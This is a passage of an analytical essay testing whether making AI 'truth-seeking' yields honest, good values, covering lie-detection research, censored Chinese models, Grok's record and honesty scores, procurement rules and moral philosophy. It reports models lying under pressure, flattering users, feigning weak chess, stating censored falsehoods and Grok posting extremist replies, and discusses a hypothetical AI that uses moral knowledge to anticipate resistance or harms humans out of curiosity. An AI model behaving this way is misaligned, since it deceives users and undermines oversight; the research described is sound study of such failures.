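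This gap is serious for political questions, because a probe trained only on textbook facts would probably miss the sycophancy of a chatbot that tells a conservative one thing and a socialist another. Adding flattering lies to the probe's training data fixes the problem for that kind of lie, but developers can add only the kinds they have thought of.

### Lie detectors that miss new lies

Researchers have also tried training models to detect lies directly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, such as when the model had to protect a celebrity family's public image. They treated answers that contradicted the first one as possible lies and had GPT-5 remove the doubtful cases.

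The researchers then trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to say whether they had lied. Given a random lie and a random honest answer, these detectors picked out the lie 95% of the time for kinds of lie they had seen in training, up from 60% before training. For new kinds, the figure was 70% to 75%, barely better than asking a model without this training. A detector trained on false denials of one ability also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role play. The detectors seemed to learn the surface features of each kind of lie, and training on more kinds didn't help.

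Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of these cases may not have been lies. A model may not know why it gave an answer, so its false explanation may be an honest guess. It may also agree with a user automatically, or change its beliefs while playing a role. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original labels, so deciding what counts as a lie was difficult.

Larger models were much better at detecting lies without special training. Qwen3-235B scored 98% to 99% when the researchers simply asked it. Most models did better when asked whether "the AI" in a conversation had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. Skill therefore seems to help models detect lies, even if it doesn't stop them from lying.

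This method would be harder to use on politics because it depends on the model's neutral answer being what it really believes. A model that has learned to give the acceptable answer to a political question may give it even without pressure. Its answers with and without pressure would then match, and the researchers would count it as honest even if it believed something else.

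## How models answer political questions

Physicists under Hitler and Stalin solved problems whose answers could be tested against reality, while the state decided what they could say about politics. Some of China's best language models are in a similar position. DeepSeek trained its model R1 to reason largely by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. A 2025 version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved 87.5% of the problems in that year's AIME, a competition for the strongest maths students in American schools. But on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it often refuses to answer or gives false answers.

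### What Chinese models know but don't say

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small Chinese models (Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking) and three much more capable ones (DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B). The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. They picked the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them in the main tests. To mark the answers, they used an uncensored American model, GPT-4.1-mini, to list more than 1,500 facts, and had a second American model check them.

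Each answer got a score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and the three most capable models all averaged below 30. When asked how Chinese policy had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B answered that the government had always protected them. Answers lost points for leaving out true facts as well as for stating false ones, so these averages don't mean that 70% of the answers were false. The researchers also chose questions that one of these models answered badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle politics in general.

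The models seem to have the correct information. Qwen3 occasionally answered truthfully without any special treatment. Casademunt and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3 model on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored ones. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%, so those facts must already have been stored in the model. When shown their own answers as if another model had written them, the Qwen3 models also identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did.

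So these models are more like Landau, who understood Stalin's government and worked for it anyway, than like Sakharov, who at first believed in it. They fail at premise 5 (saying what they know and acting on it). Honesty carrying over from unrelated subjects to politics can explain only part of the gain in truthfulness, because training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that such training simply weakens the censorship. None of their methods eliminated every falsehood.

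Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering these political questions made no significant difference to their honesty. Reasoning did make models more honest in the everyday dilemmas that Yuan and colleagues used, perhaps because the models already answered honestly by default. The Qwen3 developers had trained in a different default for the political questions.

Skill and censorship seem to be largely separate. The researchers tested a version of Llama, an American model, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It stated falsehoods on these subjects much less often than DeepSeek-R1 did, possibly because nobody had censored Llama. The Chinese models confirm Musk's warning about teaching an AI to lie, but they also show that a model can learn to reason very well about mathematics and still lie about politics.

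### Grok's record

Grok is a fairer test of Musk's plan, because its makers say they want the truth. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes both its benchmark records and its conduct. The strongest version scored 44% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, well ahead of its rivals at the time. The day before the launch, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, had praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

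xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying model. The change had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When extremists wrote to it, it wrote back like an extremist. xAI deleted the instructions, and Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. This was sycophancy, in a chatbot whose instructions told it to be blunt.

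Within days of the launch, users asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts before replying. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what its company or Musk thought. If that explanation is right, Grok inferred whose approval mattered without being told to defer to Musk, much as an evaluation simulator would. xAI then told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk said people had manipulated it with their questions.

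Musk has also deliberately had Grok's politics adjusted. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and said he was working on it. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok questions from an ideology survey, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. New evidence is unlikely to explain such quick shifts on so many subjects.

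Still, Grok doesn't simply repeat its owner's views. In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its app rankings, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Musk of manipulating X to benefit himself. When asked who was right, Grok's answer favoured Altman and cited other AI apps that had reached first place that year. A chatbot built only to please Musk would not have given that answer, but one public answer is weak evidence because Grok can answer the same question differently for different people.

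### Grok's honesty scores

xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that is standard in the industry, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time. It published one in August, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which mentions new safeguards to improve the model's "political objectivity". The company has since measured honesty with a test called MASK. Testers pressure the model to say something false, ask it separately what it believes, and count a lie if it has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

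xAI's worst model by this measure was Grok Code Fast 1, which it built for programming, a subject where answers can be checked reliably. The model lied 71.9% of the time, above the 50% limit in xAI's own safety framework, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI replied that few people would use the model as a general assistant.

Later models did better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares that model with Grok 4:

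| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure | 43% | 27% |
| Calibration error on expert-level questions (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Changes a factual answer to suit the user | 7% | 4% |
| Gives substantially different answers to users with opposite opinions | 36% | 35% |

For the last test, xAI took real conversations and made two versions of each, changing what the user believes. In a conversation about UFO sightings, for example, the user believes in aliens in one version but not in the other. Of the four tests, this one is the closest to a political conversation, and Grok hardly improved on it. Its calibration, which xAI can score against known answers, got three times better.

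xAI doesn't rely on physics to make Grok honest. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company reports that training the model to be honest reduces deception. For Grok 4.20, it had another language model judge how bad the model's behaviour was and lowered the reward accordingly. That is training on an evaluator's opinion, which Musk's argument was supposed to make less necessary.

In July 2026 Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The company, now called SpaceXAI, gives a MASK score of 0.67% for it in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. This isn't comparable with the earlier 27%, because the company no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Scores for the next model, in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), are comparable:

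| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic design | 50.9% | 53.0% |
| Computer-aided design of parts | 33.2% | 40.9% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Makes unsupported factual claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Abandons a right answer to agree with the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Grok got better at engineering and slightly worse on all three measures of honesty and accuracy. Those three rates are still very low, and SpaceXAI gives no margins of error, so Grok may not have become less honest. But these figures provide no evidence that getting better at engineering made it more honest.

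The Grok 4.5 card also includes a test of "epistemic bias". The test gives the model opposing versions of a question and checks whether it describes the facts more favourably for one side, or gives an opinion where it should stay neutral. Grok 4.5 did so 20.4% of the time. SpaceXAI left out both this test and the test with opposite opinions from the Grok 4.6 card, which came out five weeks later.

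### Musk's charge against his rivals

Musk says that other companies train their models to be politically correct. His best-known example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google apologised and said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for cases where that was plainly wrong. In this case, a developer's pursuit of a social aim did make its model less accurate.

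In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to political questions. On most questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Earlier, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models lean further left after their developers fine-tune them than before, so the lean doesn't come only from the internet text they were trained on.

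One likely source of political lean is the reward model, which scores answers during training so that people don't have to rate each one. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three reward models trained on people's ratings. All three scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones on the same topics. This supports Musk's view that training introduces a lean, though the lean could be unintended if it came from the raters' own tastes.

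The evidence that Grok is an exception is mixed. Fox News cites a Dartmouth College research lab that ranked Gemini as the least political model, and a 2025 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that ranked Grok a close second to Gemini.

### Why political truthfulness is hard to measure

A political lean is different from an error, and a test for one can be misleading about the other. Suppose a test contains 20 claims that are popular on the left, of which 14 are true, and 20 that are popular on the right, of which 10 are true. A model that is always correct agrees with 14 of the first group and 10 of the second, so it appears to lean left. A model that agrees with 12 of each appears neutral but must be wrong at least four times. A different choice of claims could reverse the apparent lean, and no one has a complete list of political claims from which to draw a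 fair sample.

Models' answers also depend on the form of the question. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models answered a popular political quiz differently when they could write freely instead of having to choose an option. Many quiz questions mix facts with values, like the minimum-wage claim discussed earlier, so they may have no correct answer.

MASK avoids some of these problems by comparing a model's answers only with its own other answers, but it can't detect a falsehood that the model has learned as fact. If a developer removed every accurate account of Tiananmen Square from the training data, the model could repeat the official version under any amount of pressure and get a perfect score for honesty.

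Researchers increasingly use other language models to decide which contested claims count as true. This worked reasonably well for the Chinese questions because many of the facts, such as the symbols people use to remember the Tiananmen protests, are well documented. An American model would be less reliable at judging which American party is right about crime.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

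Fulay and colleagues also tested whether training a model on plain facts affects its political leaning. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four sets of examples: school science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained models of three sizes on each set. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-wing statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually larger for larger models.

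The results by topic make it hard to believe that the truth leans left. The models strongly preferred left-wing statements about labour unions, but they preferred right-wing ones about taxes and the death penalty, and school science doesn't address whether the state should execute murderers.

Fulay and colleagues examined two other possible explanations for the lean. The first was that the training examples contained political material. They found very little, at most about 2% in any set, and models trained without it still showed the lean. The second was that the models had learned to respond to style. If false statements and right-wing statements both used the word "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to mark down the word instead of the falsehood. To check, they trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the 4,000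 obvious facts, but not on the other three sets, so style may explain part of the result but probably not most of it.

Two possibilities remain open. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-wing ones sound more reasonable. Or the models may have learned from the internet that people who write like science textbooks tend to hold left-wing views. Rewarding textbook facts could then have made the models favour everything associated with that style of writing, including left-wing views. That would be a form of carry-over (premise 3), but the models would be applying an association between kinds of people and opinions, without weighing evidence. The study is also a limited guide to today's chatbots, because its largest model was small and the researchers didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot.

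More recent work shows how easily developers can choose a model's political lean. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or arguing for a conservative position. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on these criteria. The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments, lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, and then trained three open models on the answers with the highest reward. All three moved to the right, even on topics left out of the training. By changing the weights, the researchers could produce leans about as varied as those of existing models.

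None of this required new facts about politics, so a model's political lean is poor evidence of whether it seeks the truth. When Gaebler and colleagues used the same method to penalise sycophancy, the models' answers depended much less on the opinion the user had expressed, again including on topics absent from their training. A developer who wants a model to tell conservatives and socialists the same thing can therefore train for that directly.

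### A legal duty to seek the truth

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler posts, President Trump made truth-seeking a condition for selling language models to the US government. His order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), defines truth-seeking as being truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. Models must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This definition covers truthfulness and part of calibration, but not how a model arrives at its views or whether it would revise them.

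A second principle requires "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The two principles can conflict. For example, the extent of racial discrimination in hiring is partly a question of fact, and a developer might wonder if a well-supported answer would count as dogma. The budget office dropped the diversity example when it restated the neutrality principle in its instructions to agencies that December.

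Those instructions, issued as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), mostly require paperwork. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or something similar, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may, but need not, ask for bias test results, and the instructions set no minimum score. The instructions applied to new contracts immediately and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and, under the order, have to pay the cost of removing the model.

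Hickok (2026) criticises the instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the minimum requirements, a company could qualify without testing its model on a political question. That leniency does reduce the risk that officials would use the rule to dictate answers. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the order to China's state-driven approach to AI. In both countries, the government defines acceptable speech for a model. But China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", whereas the American rule applies only to what the government buys and lets a vendor comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions it gives the model.

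The written requirement has been getting stricter. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance telling its contracting staff to apply both principles, though for now it exempted contracts for running sites such as its national laboratories. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause in March and sought comments on a revised version in June after companies objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI followed the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft removed those words, so contractors would have to ensure that it did.

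As of December 2026, the budget office's two-year instructions are set to lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them. If the June wording became final, a contractor would have to guarantee truthful answers even to questions with no agreed method for checking the answers.

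## Whether values have truths to find, and whether knowing them is enough

A law can require truthful answers, but some questions may have no true answer. Premise 4 of Musk's argument is that questions about values and politics have true answers, or at least better-supported ones, for an AI to find. Philosophers disagree about this, and which view is right affects what an AI could learn about a question such as whether it is wrong to eat animals.

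### Four views of moral truth

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. For a realist, this would still be true if all of us admired him, even after careful reflection.

Constructivists think that moral truths exist but depend on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think but is worth $1,000 only because people value it. On the constructivist view, moral truth can differ from current opinion. In a version that Street describes, you have a reason to do something if you would still think so after making all your value judgements coherent, so you can be wrong about your own reasons today.

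Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe anything. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone of voice. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to describe the world but are never true, which is roughly how atheists see claims about God. Philosophers usually credit this view to J. L. Mackie, though *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes that reading.

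| View | What "eating animals is wrong" amounts to | What a truth-seeking AI could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | a claim that is true or false whatever anyone thinks | the answer, if it has some way to reach it |
| Constructivism | a claim about what people's values imply after full reflection | what those values imply, possibly with different answers for different people |
| Expressivism | disapproval of eating animals | facts about animals and about people's attitudes |
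| Error theory | a claim that something has a property that nothing has | that all such claims are mistaken |

Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, are willing to call moral claims true, but on their account, calling "Stealing is wrong" true mostly repeats the disapproval of stealing. Ayer's version also has trouble with sentences like "If stealing is wrong, so is helping a thief", which people can say without disapproving of anything.

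In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. But Musk needs more than realism. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, we could all be wrong about them, so an AI would also need a way to find them. Constructivism makes the truth easier to reach but raises the question of whose values count. A model's values, if it has any, come from its training, and even with perfect reflection it might learn only what follows from those values.

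### From "is" to "ought"

Musk advised choosing axioms as close to true as possible and deducing what follows. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), identified a difficulty with doing this in ethics. He noticed that writers on morality would make statements about what is the case and then, without explanation, start making statements about what ought to be. Here is a modern example:

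- Pigs feel pain.
- Factory farms cause pigs a great deal of pain.
- Therefore factory farms are wrong.

The conclusion follows only if we add another premise, such as that it is wrong to cause great pain for the sake of cheap food. Biologists can test the first two statements, but they can't test that premise by experimenting on pigs.

This doesn't show that the missing premise is false. Pigden has argued that logic leaves the same sort of gap in every subject. No valid argument reaches an interesting conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, but that doesn't mean hedgehogs don't exist. Some realists add that nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "water" that water is H₂O. Chemists had to discover it, and perhaps people could discover in a similar way that goodness is some natural property, such as whatever makes creatures flourish. But philosophers don't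 agree on what would settle the question about goodness, whereas chemists agreed on which experiments would settle the one about water.

So Hume's gap is compatible with premise 4, but it means an AI can't get its values from physics alone. At least one of Musk's axioms would have to be about what matters.

### Mackie on disagreement

In 1977 Mackie argued that persistent moral disagreement is evidence against objective values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* recounts his example that some cultures approve of monogamy and others don't. He found it hard to believe that some cultures had access to the moral facts about marriage while others lacked it. He thought it more likely that each culture developed its own way of life and came to approve of it.

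Pomona College's *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains how physics differs from ethics. Aeroplanes built on false physics won't fly, so people from different cultures end up with much the same physics. Nothing seems to push them towards the same view of marriage. Musk makes the same point about physics when he talks about exploding rockets, but here it counts against him, because it suggests that physics has a truth to find and ethics may not.

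Realists usually reply that people agree about ethics more than they seem to. Every society has rules about killing and telling the truth, and many disputes that look moral are about facts. Societies may also be converging slowly, as they abandon rules that make people miserable. A realist can instead accept that the disagreement is deep and blame it on self-interest, which distorts views about slavery more than views about gravity. Mackie's argument seems stronger for marriage customs than for cruelty, which hardly anyone defends for its own sake.

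If separately built AIs converged on the same values, their agreement would be weak evidence of moral truth, because developers train them on much the same human writing.

### Street on evolution

Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, because creatures that treated a threat to their young as a reason to act left more descendants than those that didn't. She then asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

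If evolution shaped our values without any relation to the truth about what is valuable, then our values could be true only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She argues that careful thinking would not correct the course, because we can assess one value only by relying on others, and evolution shaped those too.

Street thinks there is a simpler explanation for our values than that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Parents who value their children protect them, which helps the children survive whether or not they are truly valuable. A belief about where the cliff edge is, by contrast, helps a walker only if it is roughly right. Street concludes that we should give up realism but not morality, since a constructivist can accept that evolution shaped the values from which moral truths arise.

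In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) replies that Street gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, he argues, evolution would have led us to roughly correct values by making us value many things that bring pleasure, even though it wasn't selecting for moral insight. If they aren't, many of our values are mistaken, and it is no objection to realism that it implies this. He may be right, but his argument doesn't show whether pleasure is in fact usually good and pain usually bad.

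Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, which is that Street's argument applies to more than values. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if the argument works, what we ought to believe on the evidence would depend on our attitudes too. Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd, and it should also trouble anyone who wants to build a truth-seeking AI.

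Evolution can indirectly influence an AI's moral judgments, because the AI learns about values from people whom evolution shaped. Developers then reward the answers that their graders accept. Street's question applies to that reward too, since a model could learn to give approved moral answers whether or not they were true.

### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematicians discover truths without any physical test, so perhaps careful argument could establish truths in ethics too. Hume complained that none of the philosophers who thought morality could be as certain as geometry had advanced a single step in proving it. His counterexample was an acorn that falls from an oak and grows into a tree that kills its parent. The relation between the two trees is the same as when a child murders a parent, but nobody blames the young oak, so he concluded that guilt can't consist in such relations.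 The obvious objection is that an oak has no intentions. Hume answered that a will is only a different cause of the same relation. His answer seems weak, because a theory of morality could count intentions among the things that matter.

A bigger difference is that mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms. A proof shows what follows from a set of axioms, and a utilitarian (who wants to maximise well-being) starts from different axioms than someone who believes in absolute rights. Each could give valid proofs that the other would reject.

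In mathematics too, the agreed axioms sometimes don't settle a question. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinity is larger than that of the whole numbers but smaller than that of all the points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians can study some systems in which it holds and others in which it fails. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that we can't treat practical questions this way, because we still have to decide what to do. A cook, for example, has to either serve the pig or spare it. An AI that is excellent at proof could check whether a moral argument is valid, but that skill wouldn't be enough to choose the axioms it should start from.

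### Reasoning about values without an external check

The most widely used method in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971. You begin with judgements about particular cases, look for principles that would explain them, and, when a judgement and a principle conflict, revise whichever seems less secure. In the "wide" version, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and findings from subjects like psychology and economics. You reach equilibrium when all of these fit together.

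Rawls wanted people to start from judgements they had made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. A chatbot should usually be well informed. But when its developer rewards it for some moral answers and not others, its judgements are hardly disinterested.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, show how two careful reasoners can start with the same views and end up disagreeing. Tweedledum and Tweedledee both think that we should maximise average well-being, and both feel that eugenics is wrong. Then someone argues that eugenics would raise average well-being. Tweedledee keeps the principle and sets the feeling aside, while Tweedledum changes the principle to fit the feeling, perhaps by adding that nobody may interfere with other people's decisions about having children. The two will probably also disagree about whether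 to pay certain couples to remain childless, though each has a consistent view and neither has made a factual mistake.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten reasoners to find out how common this is. Each moral case was a string of yes-or-no features, and each principle was a model case plus a tolerance, which limited how far other cases could differ from it. For example, the principle "YYYN, with a tolerance of 25%" accepts any case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature. When a principle conflicted with an intuition, the reasoner could ignore the intuition, change the model case, change the tolerance or come back to the problem later.

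Even simple cases allow many principles. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible model cases and n − 1 useful tolerances for each, so five features give 4 × 32 = 128 principles. If all were equally likely, two reasoners would reach the same one by chance less than 1% of the time. In the simulations, ten reasoners who began with different principles reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They converged more when they shared a starting principle, intuitions and a view of which features mattered most, but even then they didn't always agree.

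These simulated reasoners never talked to one another and could not reopen a case once they had decided it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely through discussion. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an AI will end up with humane values just because it is consistent.

Consistency doesn't guarantee truth either. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* object that a person's judgements could fit together perfectly and still be false. Someone firmly committed to killing at random, for example, might find principles to match. Defenders reply that beliefs which have survived a wide range of evidence and objections deserve more trust than beliefs nobody has examined. They can also say that when two people reach different equilibria, one of them may be unjustified because of a mistake along the way. That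 is reasonable, but deciding who made the mistake requires more moral judgements.

### What an honest inquirer can still offer

On any of the four views, some moral opinions depend on factual mistakes. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed babies barely felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had much smaller stress reactions and fewer complications afterwards. Doctors changed their practice without needing a new moral principle, because they already thought hurting babies needlessly was wrong.

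Consistency can improve people's values as well. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that people turned against slavery partly because they noticed that it contradicted their other beliefs, such as that we should be kind and promote freedom. But a slave owner could also have removed the contradiction by caring less about freedom. By seeking the truth, people can learn that two of their beliefs conflict, but not always which one to give up.

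An AI could also expose bad arguments. It could point out that a politician has moved from "is" to "ought" without defending the step, or has applied a principle to her opponents but not to her friends. This would be valuable even if error theorists were right that every moral claim is false, because people would still have to live together and make laws.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

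If an AI did discover moral truths, it would still have to say so and act on them for Premise 5 to hold. Hume wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." In his view, we can learn through reason what exists and what causes what, but only a desire can move us to act. A host who learns that a drink contains poison will pour it away if he likes his guest and serve it if he wants him dead.

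Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it. If a man says eating meat is wrong but feels no reluctance to order a steak, we may doubt that he means it. Externalists think the link is common but not necessary. They point to people with severe depression, who may still believe they ought to help their friends but feel no motivation to do it. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers, 35% favoured internalism, 30% favoured externalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

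Neither view gives much support to premise 5. If externalism is true, an AI could know what is right and not care. If internalism is true, an AI that didn't care wouldn't be making moral judgements, but it could still answer moral questions perfectly by predicting what a good person would say. Either way, users would see the same good answers and couldn't infer from them how the AI would behave. Besides, most internalists claim only that moral belief brings some motivation, which fear or ambition can outweigh, as happened with some of the physicists who understood Stalin's government and served it anyway.

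Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension. Mackie thought that an objective moral fact that by itself required people to act, whatever they wanted, would be unlike anything else in the universe. Expressivists can easily explain why moral judgements motivate people, because they think these judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, and to disapprove of something is already to be inclined against it. But on their view there are no independent moral facts for an AI to discover. Realists think there are such facts, but find it harder to explain why learning them should change what the AI wants.

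### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Learning more about metals, factories and people makes it better at making paperclips, but need not change its goal. It might learn that harming people for the sake of paperclips is wrong, and use this only to predict who will try to stop it. Bostrom thinks such a machine is possible even if Hume was wrong about human motivation, because a machine could plan extremely well without whatever makes moral beliefs motivate people.

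Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so it doesn't refute Musk's claim about better odds. A language model learns its skills and its picture of human values from the same writing, so the two may tend to go together in practice. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that training in honesty and fairness can spread widely. But if Bostrom is right, developers can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals, so they need evidence that their own training method does.

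### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk has another argument that avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require an AI to find moral truths. He told Patel that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe. An AI with that mission should therefore want there to be more intelligence, of more kinds, lasting longer. It should also want to know what will become of humanity. Since people are far more interesting than the rocks on Mars, it would rather watch them flourish than wipe them out.

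Patel answered that humans are curious about the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for. In a 2018 interview with Axios, Musk had used apes as a warning, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into very small habitats.

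People protect chimpanzees largely because they care about them, and curiosity doesn't seem to be the reason. Scientists were curious enough about chimpanzees to infect them with human diseases, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on them only in 2015.

Musk told Patel that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would remind it that humanity is "your daddy". That reminder appeals to family loyalty, a value that doesn't follow from curiosity. It is close to programming in a morality, which Musk had hoped to avoid.

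### Whether people are interesting enough

Patel also asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk said they are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that humans may not be as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. To justify being kept, humans would have to be more interesting than the best thing an AI could make from the same matter and energy, which is a much higher standard than being more interesting than Mars.

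Musk's answer was about variety. He expects robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy, but one more identical robot adds almost nothing of interest. Destroying humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose everything it could learn by watching people develop. The point about resources is a good one, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone.

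But as Patel pointed out, an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection and adds that Musk switched goals during the argument, from understanding the universe to watching interesting things happen. These goals can conflict, because an AI that only wants to know where humanity is going could most easily be sure of the answer by keeping humanity from going anywhere.

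Alexander had criticised an earlier version of the plan in 2023, although he liked the thinking behind it. He objected that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn all it wanted about happy people and move on, or decide that scanning humans and running simulations took fewer resources than keeping a society going. Curiosity gives an AI a reason to keep its subjects available, but not necessarily free or happy.

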